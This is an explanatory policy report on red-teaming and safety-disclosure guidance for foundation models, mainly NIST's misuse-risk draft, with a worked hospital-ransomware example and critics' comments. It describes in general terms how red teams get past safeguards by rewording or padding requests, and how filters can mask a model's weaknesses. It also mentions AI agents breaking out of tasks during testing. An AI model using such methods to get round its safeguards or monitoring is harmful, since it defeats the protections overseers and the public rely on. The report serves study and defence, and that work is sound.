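# Voluntary Guidance and Binding Rules on Red-Teaming and Safety Disclosure for Foundation Models

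## Red-teaming, safety disclosure and the kinds of rules that govern them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The same model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published recommendations on how developers should red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous flaws, and on what developers should disclose about safety. Much of this advice is not legally binding, especially in the United States, where it comes largely from agencies with no statutory power to enforce it. The European Union and some American states have since passed laws that bind developers.

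Both the advice and the laws focus on the developer, the organisation that trains a model and first makes it available. A firm that builds a medical or legal product on someone else's foundation model takes on the model's flaws along with its abilities, and it knows far less about how the model was made. One of the main American texts is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It covers only "dual-use" models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that they perform well, at tasks that threaten security or public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. A model still counts as dual-use if its developer has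 added safeguards against such use.

A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them. "General-purpose AI model" is the term used in European law, and for most purposes it means the same thing as "foundation model".

### Testing a capability and testing a safeguard

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. NIST defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", most often done by a dedicated team that acts as an adversary would. For example, if a chatbot is supposed to refuse to help with cyberattacks, a red-teamer might try to get that help by rewording the request or padding it with other text, which often works.

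A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. Evaluators may give it exam questions or a practice computer system to break into. They may also run an "uplift study", in which people attempt a task, such as a laboratory procedure, with the model's help. To bring out the model's best performance, NIST recommends adjusting the prompts, adding software tools and even retraining the model. It also tells evaluators to allow for any further effort that a real attacker could make. A red team instead tries to defeat the safeguards, which include refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access.

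A red-team result means little without a capability evaluation, and vice versa. Getting past a model's safeguards adds no danger if the model knows nothing useful about pathogens, but if a capability evaluation finds real skill with pathogens, a great deal depends on whether the safeguards hold. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A capability evaluation of the underlying model is therefore relevant to both products, but a red team's failure to get past Fable's safeguards would be no evidence about Mythos.

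Usage is looser than this distinction suggests. The glossary in NIST's draft includes discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the things a red team looks for, but the draft's practical advice treats red-teaming only as a test of whether an attacker could bypass the safeguards. The draft also mentions the older kind of red team, which tries to break into the company's computers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming or on how to assess it, and reported a concern that some of it is done for show. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the more automated approaches blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of test prompts. A company that says it has "red-teamed" a model may therefore mean either months of attacks by experts or an automated run overnight.

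A test that finds no harmful answers can also prove only a limited amount, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose each prompt has a chance *p* of drawing out a harmful answer, and a tester runs *n* independent prompts. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the true failure rate is one in a hundred, a test of 1,000 prompts will produce no harmful answers only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a tester who sees none can be fairly sure the rate is lower. If the true rate is one in a million, the same test will produce none 999 times in 1,000, so the tester learns almost nothing about whether the model fails at that rate.

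*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the boundary between the two situations. The lowest harm rate that a test can rule out falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so a harm ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many trials. Kaur then audits eight evaluation suites and finds them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, the ones governments worry about most. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. Kaur extends the bound to human and automated red teams that adapt as they go. The value of their tests depends on how much the results would differ between a safe model and an unsafe one, and a high count of successful attacks doesn't make up for a small difference.

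The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also reports, less formally, that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or money. Results also depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Readers therefore need to know how a red team got its result, which is one reason rules on testing and rules on disclosure tend to appear together.

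### What developers disclose, and to whom

Safety disclosure is what a developer reports about a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The best-known form is the system card, also called a model card, which is published with the model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released and cited outside tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", a judgement nobody could have learned by using the product.

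A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at given levels of risk. Many of the promises in these frameworks are conditional. For example, a company may promise to tighten security and restrict access if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Some companies also publish transparency reports, which describe how they manage risk in general and need not concern any one model.

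Safety disclosures have audiences besides the public. Firms that build on a model need to know which precautions are left to them. Other developers can use reports of misuse, as well as threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, for what task, by what steps and with what harm. Governments may receive material that nobody else should see, since a full account of how a red team bypassed a filter would show others how to do the same. NIST accepts that a developer may share some details only with national security authorities. This secrecy is reasonable, but it means that readers of a public system card must take a good deal on trust.

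### Guidance, pledges and binding rules

Governments have tried to influence all this with three kinds of instrument. Guidance is an official recommendation that creates no legal duty. A pledge is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, with no legal penalty of its own for breach. A binding rule is a duty in a statute or regulation whose breach has legal consequences. One sentence, written three ways, shows the difference:

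- Guidance: "developers should red-team".
- Pledge: "we will red-team".
- Binding rule: "developers shall red-team, or pay".

Guidance worded as "should" leaves the decision with the developer. A company that ignores it breaks no rule, and NIST calls its own draft "voluntary guidelines" and leaves room for other practices that achieve the same ends. A commitment worded as "we will" gives outsiders a promise to compare with the company's conduct, but it covers only the companies that chose to sign. A rule worded as "shall" also applies to developers who would never have agreed to it, and adding "or pay" requires somebody with the power to collect the penalty.

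An instrument's title is a poor guide to whether it is voluntary or binding. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, which President Trump described as "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the announcement came with no enforcement mechanism, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) correctly calls the pact voluntary. A voluntary instrument can also support a binding one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the code.

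### Four questions to ask of any instrument

Knowing which of the three kinds an instrument belongs to is of limited use, because a statute can be weak and a pledge can be precise. A better guide to what the instrument will do in practice is who must act, what exactly they must do, who checks, and what happens if they don't comply.

Small changes in wording can change who must act. The pledges the White House obtained in July 2023 applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Under the earlier wording, a company behind the frontier could have released its most powerful model yet without the pledges applying to it.

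It is often harder to tell exactly what companies must do. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score companies on them, because the pledges gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Sometimes outsiders cannot assess the requirements at all because the text is unpublished. An executive order of 2 June 2026 rests on a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, and three months later the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the President to publish the framework.

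Depending on the rule, nobody may check compliance, or the check may be done by the company itself, an auditor it hires or a public body that can demand documents. In December 2026 the six signatories of the September accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

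A company that fails to comply may face no consequence, bad press, a fine or a court order. Wang and colleagues note that without a penalty, a company can decline to take part, claim to take part but change nothing, do half of what it promised, or comply in a way that no outsider can verify. A penalty addresses those evasions only if the other three questions also have good answers. A heavy fine for breaching a vague duty that nobody monitors may well have less effect than a precise promise checked by an honest auditor.

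### The main instruments, July 2023 to December 2026

Governments began with guidance and pledges in 2023 because neither needed a legislative vote, and because methods of testing models were too immature to support a precise legal duty. Voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment, and countries with different legal systems can easily adopt the same measures. The companies that made the White House pledges said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

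| Date | Instrument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments (seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024) | Pledge |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Guidance |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to establish red-teaming guidelines (revoked January 2025) | Order to agencies |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (16 developers) | Pledge |
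| July 2024 | NIST's Generative AI Profile | Guidance |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force (duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025) | Binding rule |
| January 2025 | NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, second public draft | Guidance |
| February 2025 | G7 reporting framework for developers of advanced AI | Guidance |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Guidance, tied to the AI Act |
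| September 2025 | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Binding rule |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding rule |
| June 2026 | US executive order with a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models | Order to agencies, with guidance |
| September 2026 | White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (six companies) | Pledge |
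| December 2026 | Deadlines under the Joint Commitment: auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Pledge |

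## What the guidance tells developers to do when they red-team a model

The fullest American advice on red-teaming is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It covers the deliberate use of a model to do harm, not accidents. NIST sets out seven objectives and suggests 20 practices for meeting them, one of which is red-teaming the safeguards. This relies heavily on the earlier practices, which supply the description of the attacker that the team will imitate.

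### A draft without a final version

The draft stems from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, published a first draft in July 2024. More than 70 experts commented, and a second draft followed on 15 January 2025. The institute explained in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that it had added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, as well as advice for developers of open models and for companies other than developers.

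President Trump revoked the executive order that month. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* page, last updated in January 2025, lists the text only as a second public draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

NIST has since written about neighbouring subjects without replacing its advice on red-teaming:

- **Benchmarks.** In January 2026 CAISI announced draft practices for automated benchmark tests in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and said it expected to cover other kinds of evaluation later. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) deals with the statistics of benchmarks.
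- **Monitoring.** NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) is a catalogue of unsolved problems, among them scattered logs, a lack of trusted standards and the question of how often to monitor.
- **Blind tests.** Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme that gives developers test data their models have not seen, beginning with image analysis.
- **Incidents during testing.** In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offered ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent breaks out of its task during training or evaluation. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing test environments.

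Similarly, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excluded red-teaming from the scope of its best-practice document on evaluations. The January 2025 draft therefore remains the main American text on how to test a model's safeguards against misuse.

### Before training: who might misuse the model, and how much it would help them

This invented example, including its figures, illustrates the steps. A developer planning a new model worries about gangs with little technical skill that want to break into hospitals' computers and demand ransoms.

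The developer first forecasts what the model will be able to do (Practice 1.1). NIST recommends looking at "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities. The most useful ones have many users and have been studied extensively, so the developer can learn from them how often people attempt misuse and how well safeguards work. When a forecast is uncertain, NIST suggests testing the new model more often during development. In the invented case, the company's previous model completed 6 of 20 exercises on a practice computer network, and the company expects the new one to complete between 8 and 14.

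The next step is to write threat profiles (Practice 1.2), which should also note where the model would help. One capability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a hostile state would use the same skill at finding software flaws in different ways. In this example, the profile describes five people with a small budget and 12 weeks. They must choose a hospital, get into its network, take control of its records and collect the money. The model would help mainly with getting into the network and taking control of the records.

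For each profile the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be (Practice 1.3). NIST wants the estimate to be of marginal risk, the risk that this model adds to what attackers can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm with existing tools

Suppose such gangs already succeed against two hospitals a year, and would succeed against five if they had the new model without safeguards. At an average loss of $4 million per hospital, the marginal risk is $12 million a year. But if the gangs can download a free model that lets them succeed against four, the new model adds only one more hospital, and the marginal risk is $4 million a year.

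The choice of baseline has therefore cut the estimate by two thirds, though the model is the same. This baseline makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally useful one is free. It works less well for an industry, because if each company counts its rivals' latest models as existing tools, each can truthfully report that it has added little risk while the total keeps rising.

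The developer should also plan its safeguards at this stage and decide what it will do if they prove inadequate (Objective 2). It should plan separately for theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring (Objective 3). NIST is unusually firm that if a model's safety depends partly on secrecy, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. The developer still decides what level of risk is low enough.

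### Measuring what the model can do

Practice 4.1 covers capability evaluations before release. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and running realistic ones only if the cheap ones are inconclusive or indicate a danger. This works because an easy test is informative mainly when a model fails it. A model that cannot spot security flaws in short snippets of code is unlikely to find them in real software, but one that can may or may not be dangerous. NIST warns that cheap benchmarks sometimes indicate a danger that stricter tests do not confirm.

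An appendix to the NIST guidance ranks tests by how closely they match the misuse. The closest tests use the real task under controlled conditions, such as an authorised attempt to break into a company's network. Where that would be too dangerous, evaluators can use a harmless substitute that needs the same skills, or test a single difficult step. A weak result on one necessary step is good evidence that the model can't complete the whole task. Tests of loosely related skills rank lower, and NIST would use them only where a large error is tolerable.

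Developers should test a model during training, after training, and again once it is part of a product. They should also keep test questions out of the training data, because otherwise a model may do well only by having memorised the answers. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) raised this problem in their comments on the first draft.

In the hospital case, the new model scores high on a set of automated questions, but the result is inconclusive. It then completes 11 of the 20 network exercises, in line with the forecast. The developer pays for an uplift study with 40 novices. Twelve of the 20 who have the model's help finish a practice intrusion, compared with 4 of the 20 who don't. The difference is 40 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 68. NIST tells developers to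 analyse such uncertainties but sets no score at which a capability becomes dangerous. This developer decides that the model does help novices and that its safeguards will have to prevent misuse.

### Testing whether the safeguards hold

Practice 4.2 contains the red-teaming advice itself. The aim is to test whether a well-resourced team can misuse the model in realistic conditions. Most of the recommendations are meant to keep the team from failing for reasons that would not stop a real attacker.

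NIST advises developers to give the red team a clearly defined goal, a measure of success chosen by the developer, and a reason to try hard. If the real goal would be dangerous or unethical, the team can attempt a substitute, but it must be at least as easy. If the substitute were harder, the team's failure would reveal very little about whether it could achieve the real goal.

Developers should choose red-teamers who are able to find a model's problems. NIST suggests considering their expertise in the subject, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives. An employee whose bonus depends on the launch date, for example, has a reason not to find problems.

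The developer should compare the red team's skill, money and time with those of the attacker in the threat profile. Few companies can pay a team to work for as long as a patient criminal would. NIST therefore suggests making the team's job easier, for example by dividing the task into parts or giving the team more access than an attacker would have.

The red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could learn. The developer should also find the lowest level of access the team needs to succeed, from ordinary use over the internet to having the model's code and parameters. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. It also tells developers to allow for the possibility that ways to bypass the safeguards may become public after the test.

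Red-teaming can breach the developer's terms of service. NIST suggests waiving those terms and legal liability so that red-teamers don't have to hold back.

In the hospital case, the developer hires six people for four weeks. The developer counts an attempt as successful if an outside expert judges that the model's answer would let a novice complete one of the practice exercises.

| | Red team | Gang in the threat profile |
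|---|---|---|
| People | Six, including two security specialists | Five, none of them specialists |
| Time | 960 hours | 2,400 hours |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Full design documents | Whatever is public |
| Cost of being caught | None | Loss of the account, possible arrest |

The team makes 400 attempts and succeeds in six, a rate of 1.5%. An attacker needs only one success, and if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 tries is 1 − 0.985<sup>100</sup>, or about 78%. The team also averages one success per 160 hours of effort. At that rate, the gang would succeed about 15 times in 12 weeks if it were as skilled as the team. NIST leaves the measure of success to the developer, so a company could publish the 1.5% rate, and a critic could fairly cite the estimate of 15 successes instead.

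Comparing the red team with the attacker takes just as much judgement. The red team has more skill than the gang but less time, and NIST offers no formula for weighing skill against time. It asks the developer to make up any remaining gap "to the extent possible".

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which is final, gives broader advice on red-teaming. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) records that NIST issued it on 26 July 2024, along with the first draft of AI 800-1. The profile covers problems that AI 800-1 leaves out, such as bias and false statements, and allows red teams made up of members of the public as well as experts. That suits its subject, since an ordinary user may be the best person to notice an insulting or misleading answer. Practice 4.2 is narrower and much more exact about how a team should compare with a real attacker.

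### From test results to a release decision

Objective 5 concerns the decision to release. The developer should add safeguards in proportion to the risk and have evidence that they work before relying on them (Practice 5.1). It should then estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place (Practice 5.2). If the developer adds a safeguard in response to the red team's findings, NIST suggests that it consider red-teaming the model again.

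The hospital developer adds a stronger filter and starts closing the accounts of users who repeatedly ask for forbidden help. The red team makes another 400 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.75%, because that rate would produce no successes in 400 attempts about one time in 20. At 0.75%, a gang that could make 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get through. If the developer closed the gang's account after 20 attempts, the gang's chance of getting through would be about 14%, unless it could keep opening new accounts. Much of the protection therefore comes from monitoring accounts, which the red team's 400 attempts did not test.

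The developer now estimates that gangs with the guarded model would succeed against 2.5 hospitals a year instead of two, a residual marginal risk of $2 million a year. NIST suggests considering adding a "margin of safety" because attackers will keep learning after the release, and a larger one where the harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain (Practice 5.3). This developer doubles its figure to $4 million.

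The company decides whether $4 million a year is acceptable. If it tolerates losses of up to $3 million, it would release the model unless it left a margin, in which case it would hold the model back. Either decision is consistent with the guidance, because NIST only asks developers to consider leaving a margin. If the risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards, take more time to improve the estimate, or give access to fewer people.

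The first draft was stricter on these points. In July 2024 NIST titled this practice "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" and listed cancelling the release as an option alongside modifying or delaying it. By January 2025 NIST had removed cancelling from the practice. It had also redefined the margin of safety. In 2024 the margin was the gap between the estimated risk and the company's tolerance, so a company that had written down its tolerance could check whether it had left a margin. In the 2025 text it is the gap between the estimated risk and the real-world risk, which nobody can observe before release.

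### Who does the testing, before and after release

Employees know the model best and can work with secrets that a company won't share, but they have a stake in the result. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil-liberties group, accepted in its comments on the second draft that some threat profiles depend on information too sensitive for outsiders. But it argued that developers should not rely on internal experts alone, since outside experts have less stake in a favourable result. Contractors are less independent than other outside experts because they hope the company will hire them again.

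Governments can supply what companies lack, especially classified knowledge of real attackers, and they also run their own tests. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. This benchmark evaluates the model's capability but does not test its safeguards.

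Under Objective 6, developers keep testing after release. NIST suggests scanning for misuse with cheap automated tools and having people check what the tools flag. It also recommends red-teaming the detection system, which in the hospital case would test the part of the defence that the 400 attempts did not cover. Responding to misuse is harder for open models, because a developer can do little to recall published weights. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presented as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

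Independent researchers often find flaws at this stage without being hired to look for them, and they run a legal risk in doing so. Under Practice 6.4, a developer would publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and how the developer will respond. It would also publish a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow that policy. NIST adds that developers might give vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Under Practice 6.5, the developer would pay bounties for flaws, as software firms have long done for bugs.

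A safe harbour of this kind is useful but narrow. The company writes the disclosure policy, so it also decides in large part who qualifies for protection. If the policy forbade researchers to publish anything for a year, those who followed it would be safe from the company's lawsuits but could not publicly warn anyone during that time. A company can also waive only its own claims, so its promise does not bind a prosecutor or another firm whose systems the research touched.

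### How much a red team's result is worth

NIST says that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. It adds that evaluators may lack an attacker's time or expertise, and that some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

CDT and the research institute Data & Society had already made harsher criticisms in joint comments on the first draft. They cited a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues, *Red Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, which warns that careless red-teaming can be uninformative or merely a show. Red teams at the time ranged from individual crowdworkers to groups of experts to other AI models. A team tests only the attacks it thinks of, so specialists in elaborate cyberattacks may never try simple fraud.

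CDT and Data & Society also drew on a RAND red-team study of biological attacks. In that study, a team's success depended largely on whether it could get past the model's refusals. A team without that skill might therefore report that a model is safe when the team was just too inexperienced to get past its refusals.

More recent figures suggest that red-teaming is better at comparing models than at certifying one as safe. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from Scale AI, a company that sells AI testing. On 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, but they depend on what the testers counted as a violation, and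 a vendor has an interest in showing that its tests find problems. A persistent attacker would also reword a refused prompt, so a rate under 1% in this test may be much higher in practice.

Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask for security help are defending something. Practice 4.2 doesn't measure such refusals, so a model that refused every question about computers would do very well on it. Elsewhere, though, NIST tells developers to weigh the downsides of their safeguards.

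### What critics asked NIST to change

Commenters on the first draft asked for different changes. CDT and Data & Society wanted a broader view of harm and more social expertise. Schuett and colleagues wanted heavier duties for the most capable models and lighter ones for the rest. Industry groups worried about advice that nobody yet knew how to follow. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the Center for Data Innovation at the think tank ITIF, asked for four improvements. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) wanted red-teaming to cover products that other companies build on a model.

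| Request | Who made it | Response in the January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Test in realistic settings, including finished products | CDT and Data & Society; CITP | Largely met in Practice 4.2 |
| Admit that safeguards themselves are immature | CDT and Data & Society | Met: NIST added the point to its list of challenges |
| Tailor the advice to open models | Schuett and colleagues; Center for Data Innovation | Largely met |
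| Stop basing release decisions on risk thresholds, and use capability thresholds | Schuett and colleagues | Partly met: NIST dropped the instruction to set a risk threshold and tells developers to match safeguards to capabilities |
| Add a mechanism for reporting incidents | Center for Data Innovation | Partly met: reporting channels now serve the public as well as staff |
| Label some practices "aspirational" | SIIA | Partly met: a footnote concedes that some objectives may be out of reach |
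| Specify the models in scope, for example those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Schuett and colleagues | No change to the definition |
| Ask for a "safety case", a structured argument that a release is safe enough | Schuett and colleagues | Absent from the main text |
| Address AI agents, including networks of them | Schuett and colleagues; Center for Data Innovation | No specific advice in the monitoring practices |
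| Cover misuse that involves bias, discrimination or false statements | CDT and Data & Society | No change, though NIST states the limits of its scope more clearly |

There are reasonable arguments for both a broader and a narrower scope. CDT and Data & Society pointed out that sexual images made without consent, which the guidance covers, mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people. A developer that ignores discrimination may therefore misjudge who is at risk, or build a filter that works badly for the people who most need it. But a document that covered every harm might be too long and vague to use. In its 2025 comments, CDT accepted that no single text could cover everything and called the second draft "a marked improvement".

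NIST's advice on independence became weaker between the drafts. In 2024 it told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". By 2025 independence was only one of several factors to consider when choosing a team, so a company could consider it and still use its own staff. The change makes the advice easier for small developers to follow and lets companies keep sensitive material in-house. But it seems a serious drawback that the change also removes the one instruction that would have kept a developer from evaluating its own work.

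CDT asked NIST to explicitly recommend using independent experts for threat profiles, capability evaluations and red teams, and to have developers open their models to independent evaluators before release. It also asked for social scientists among the experts and for monitoring methods that protect users' privacy. Other commenters were more satisfied. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the added detail on timelines, and AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. NIST has not issued a third draft or a final version, so CDT's requests remain unanswered.

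## What the guidance tells developers to disclose

Objective 7, the last in NIST's draft, covers how much safety information a developer should share. By the time it releases a model, the developer may have threat profiles, test results, a red team's notes and an estimate of the remaining risk. The objective's three practices cover reports to the public, details for other companies and reports of misuse. NIST hopes that disclosure will help people understand a developer's safety work, hold the developer to account, collaborate and advance the science. Companies can collaborate by exchanging information privately, but accountability usually requires them to publish information they would rather keep private.

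### Transparency reports for the public (Practice 7.1)

A developer that follows Practice 7.1 regularly publishes a transparency report on misuse. The report gives the methods and results of tests from before and after release, and describes the safeguards on each channel for accessing the model. It covers training data relevant to misuse, such as how the developer filtered out dangerous biology. It also explains how the developer assesses risks and decides on releases, and what it plans to improve.

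Part of the report is for firms that build on the model. Suppose the hospital developer from the previous section filters requests on its own website. The filter doesn't work when another firm runs the model on its own servers, so that firm needs to know that it must supply one itself.

NIST suggests updating the report regularly, for instance with each major version. It doesn't specify when to publish relative to the model's launch, so a company could publish a month later and still follow the advice. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the same day it released the model, but companies have published other cards late or not at all.

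NIST says a developer should describe its evaluations as fully as it can without endangering public safety, and its safeguards as fully as it can without making them ineffective. Neither exception lets a developer withhold details to avoid embarrassment or protect a commercial advantage. For training data, NIST's only condition is "when possible", so a company that keeps its sources secret for fear of copyright suits could plausibly claim to have followed the guidance.

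### Details for other companies (Practice 7.2)

Practice 7.2 covers sharing risk-management methods in more depth with other developers, firms that deploy the model and others in the supply chain. For the level of detail, NIST refers to the documentation lists that follow each practice in the draft. For a capability evaluation, the list includes the tasks, the results, a representative part of the test data and a description of the method detailed enough for someone else to repeat it. For a release decision, it includes the company's basis for concluding that it had managed the risk adequately. A developer that prefers a different practice would document it to a similar standard and explain why it works at least as well.

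NIST also wants developers to share threat profiles with each other and the public, so that each company doesn't have to work out from scratch how a criminal gang, for example, might use a model. A footnote exempts classified or highly sensitive information that few people know. The guidance sets no timetable for sharing, but developers would keep a summary of what kinds of information they share and with whom. Without that summary, an outsider could not tell whether any sharing had taken place.

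NIST marks one item on these lists "for internal use". The item, from the earlier practice on reporting channels (6.3), covers possible limitations of the evaluations and safeguards, weaknesses in the company's risk management, and errors the company has detected in its own disclosures. Staff probably write more frankly when they don't expect publication. But a hospital that relied on a mistaken system card would want to know about the mistake, and Objective 7 doesn't expressly recommend that developers publish corrections.

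### Reports of misuse (Practice 7.3)

Under NIST's Practice 7.3, the developer would decide which kinds of misuse to report, collect verified cases in a commonly used format and pass them to relevant third parties, such as AI incident databases and other developers. It would also describe its reporting process, with an example of an incident and who would be told about it. It may withhold details after weighing the benefits and risks of disclosure.

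NIST gives no deadline for reporting, and the word "verified" gives a cautious company a reason to wait. But a warning is most useful within hours, because a gang that loses its account with one developer can open another with a rival the same afternoon. A report three months later would help researchers count attacks but would come too late to stop the gang. The developer also decides which events are reportable, and it could define them so narrowly that it never has to report anything.

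A company also can't report misuse it doesn't know about. To address this, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposed an extra practice in its March 2025 comments to NIST, in which developers would study the cases their monitoring at first missed, work out why some responses failed, and share the lessons along the supply chain.

### What to record about a red-team exercise

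For each red-teaming exercise, the developer would document the risks addressed, the goal it gave the team, the team's composition and expertise, and the team's resources, access and time (Practice 4.2). The developer would also summarize the results at a high level, including how far the team succeeded and how the team interprets the outcome.

The words "each exercise" matter because the record of a single exercise can mislead. In the hospital example, the red team got through six times in its first 400 attempts and not at all in the next 400, after the developer had strengthened the filter. A developer that documented only the second exercise could truthfully report that its red team had found no way through. A reader with both records would know that the first filter had failed, and could ask how thoroughly anyone had tested the strengthened filter.

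OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) shows how much a published summary can differ from this list. One paragraph of the card's opening safety overview covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The table compares that paragraph with NIST's items.

| NIST's item | What OpenAI's overview paragraph gives | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks addressed | Jailbreaks in general, including over longer interactions | Partly |
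| Goal given to the team | Nothing | No |
| Composition and expertise | Internal and external testing, plus automated attackers | Partly |
| Resources | The company's latest automated attackers, with no number or budget | Partly |
| Level of access | Nothing | No |
| Time | Nothing | No |
| Results | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, with no success rate | Partly |
| The team's own interpretation | Nothing | No |

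These gaps are only in the overview, which has to be short. The body of the card has a section on jailbreaks, with one set of fixed tests and one of multi-turn conversations. It takes up about two pages, compared with about 27 on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. In a separate post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI describes several layers of defence against cyber misuse: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. To interpret a jailbreak result, a reader needs to know which of these layers the testers faced.

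An outside test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why access belongs on the list. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, examined the model before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions built on the same underlying model. One had its full safeguards, one lacked the separate filters that check for dangerous biology, and one had no biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on 13 November, four days before the launch.

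Every version with full safeguards refused to help with a set of requests about evading screening, but an early version without the separate filters rarely refused. The filters had been masking a weakness in the model itself. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off. A team with access only to the finished product would have seen every request refused and might well have reported no problems.

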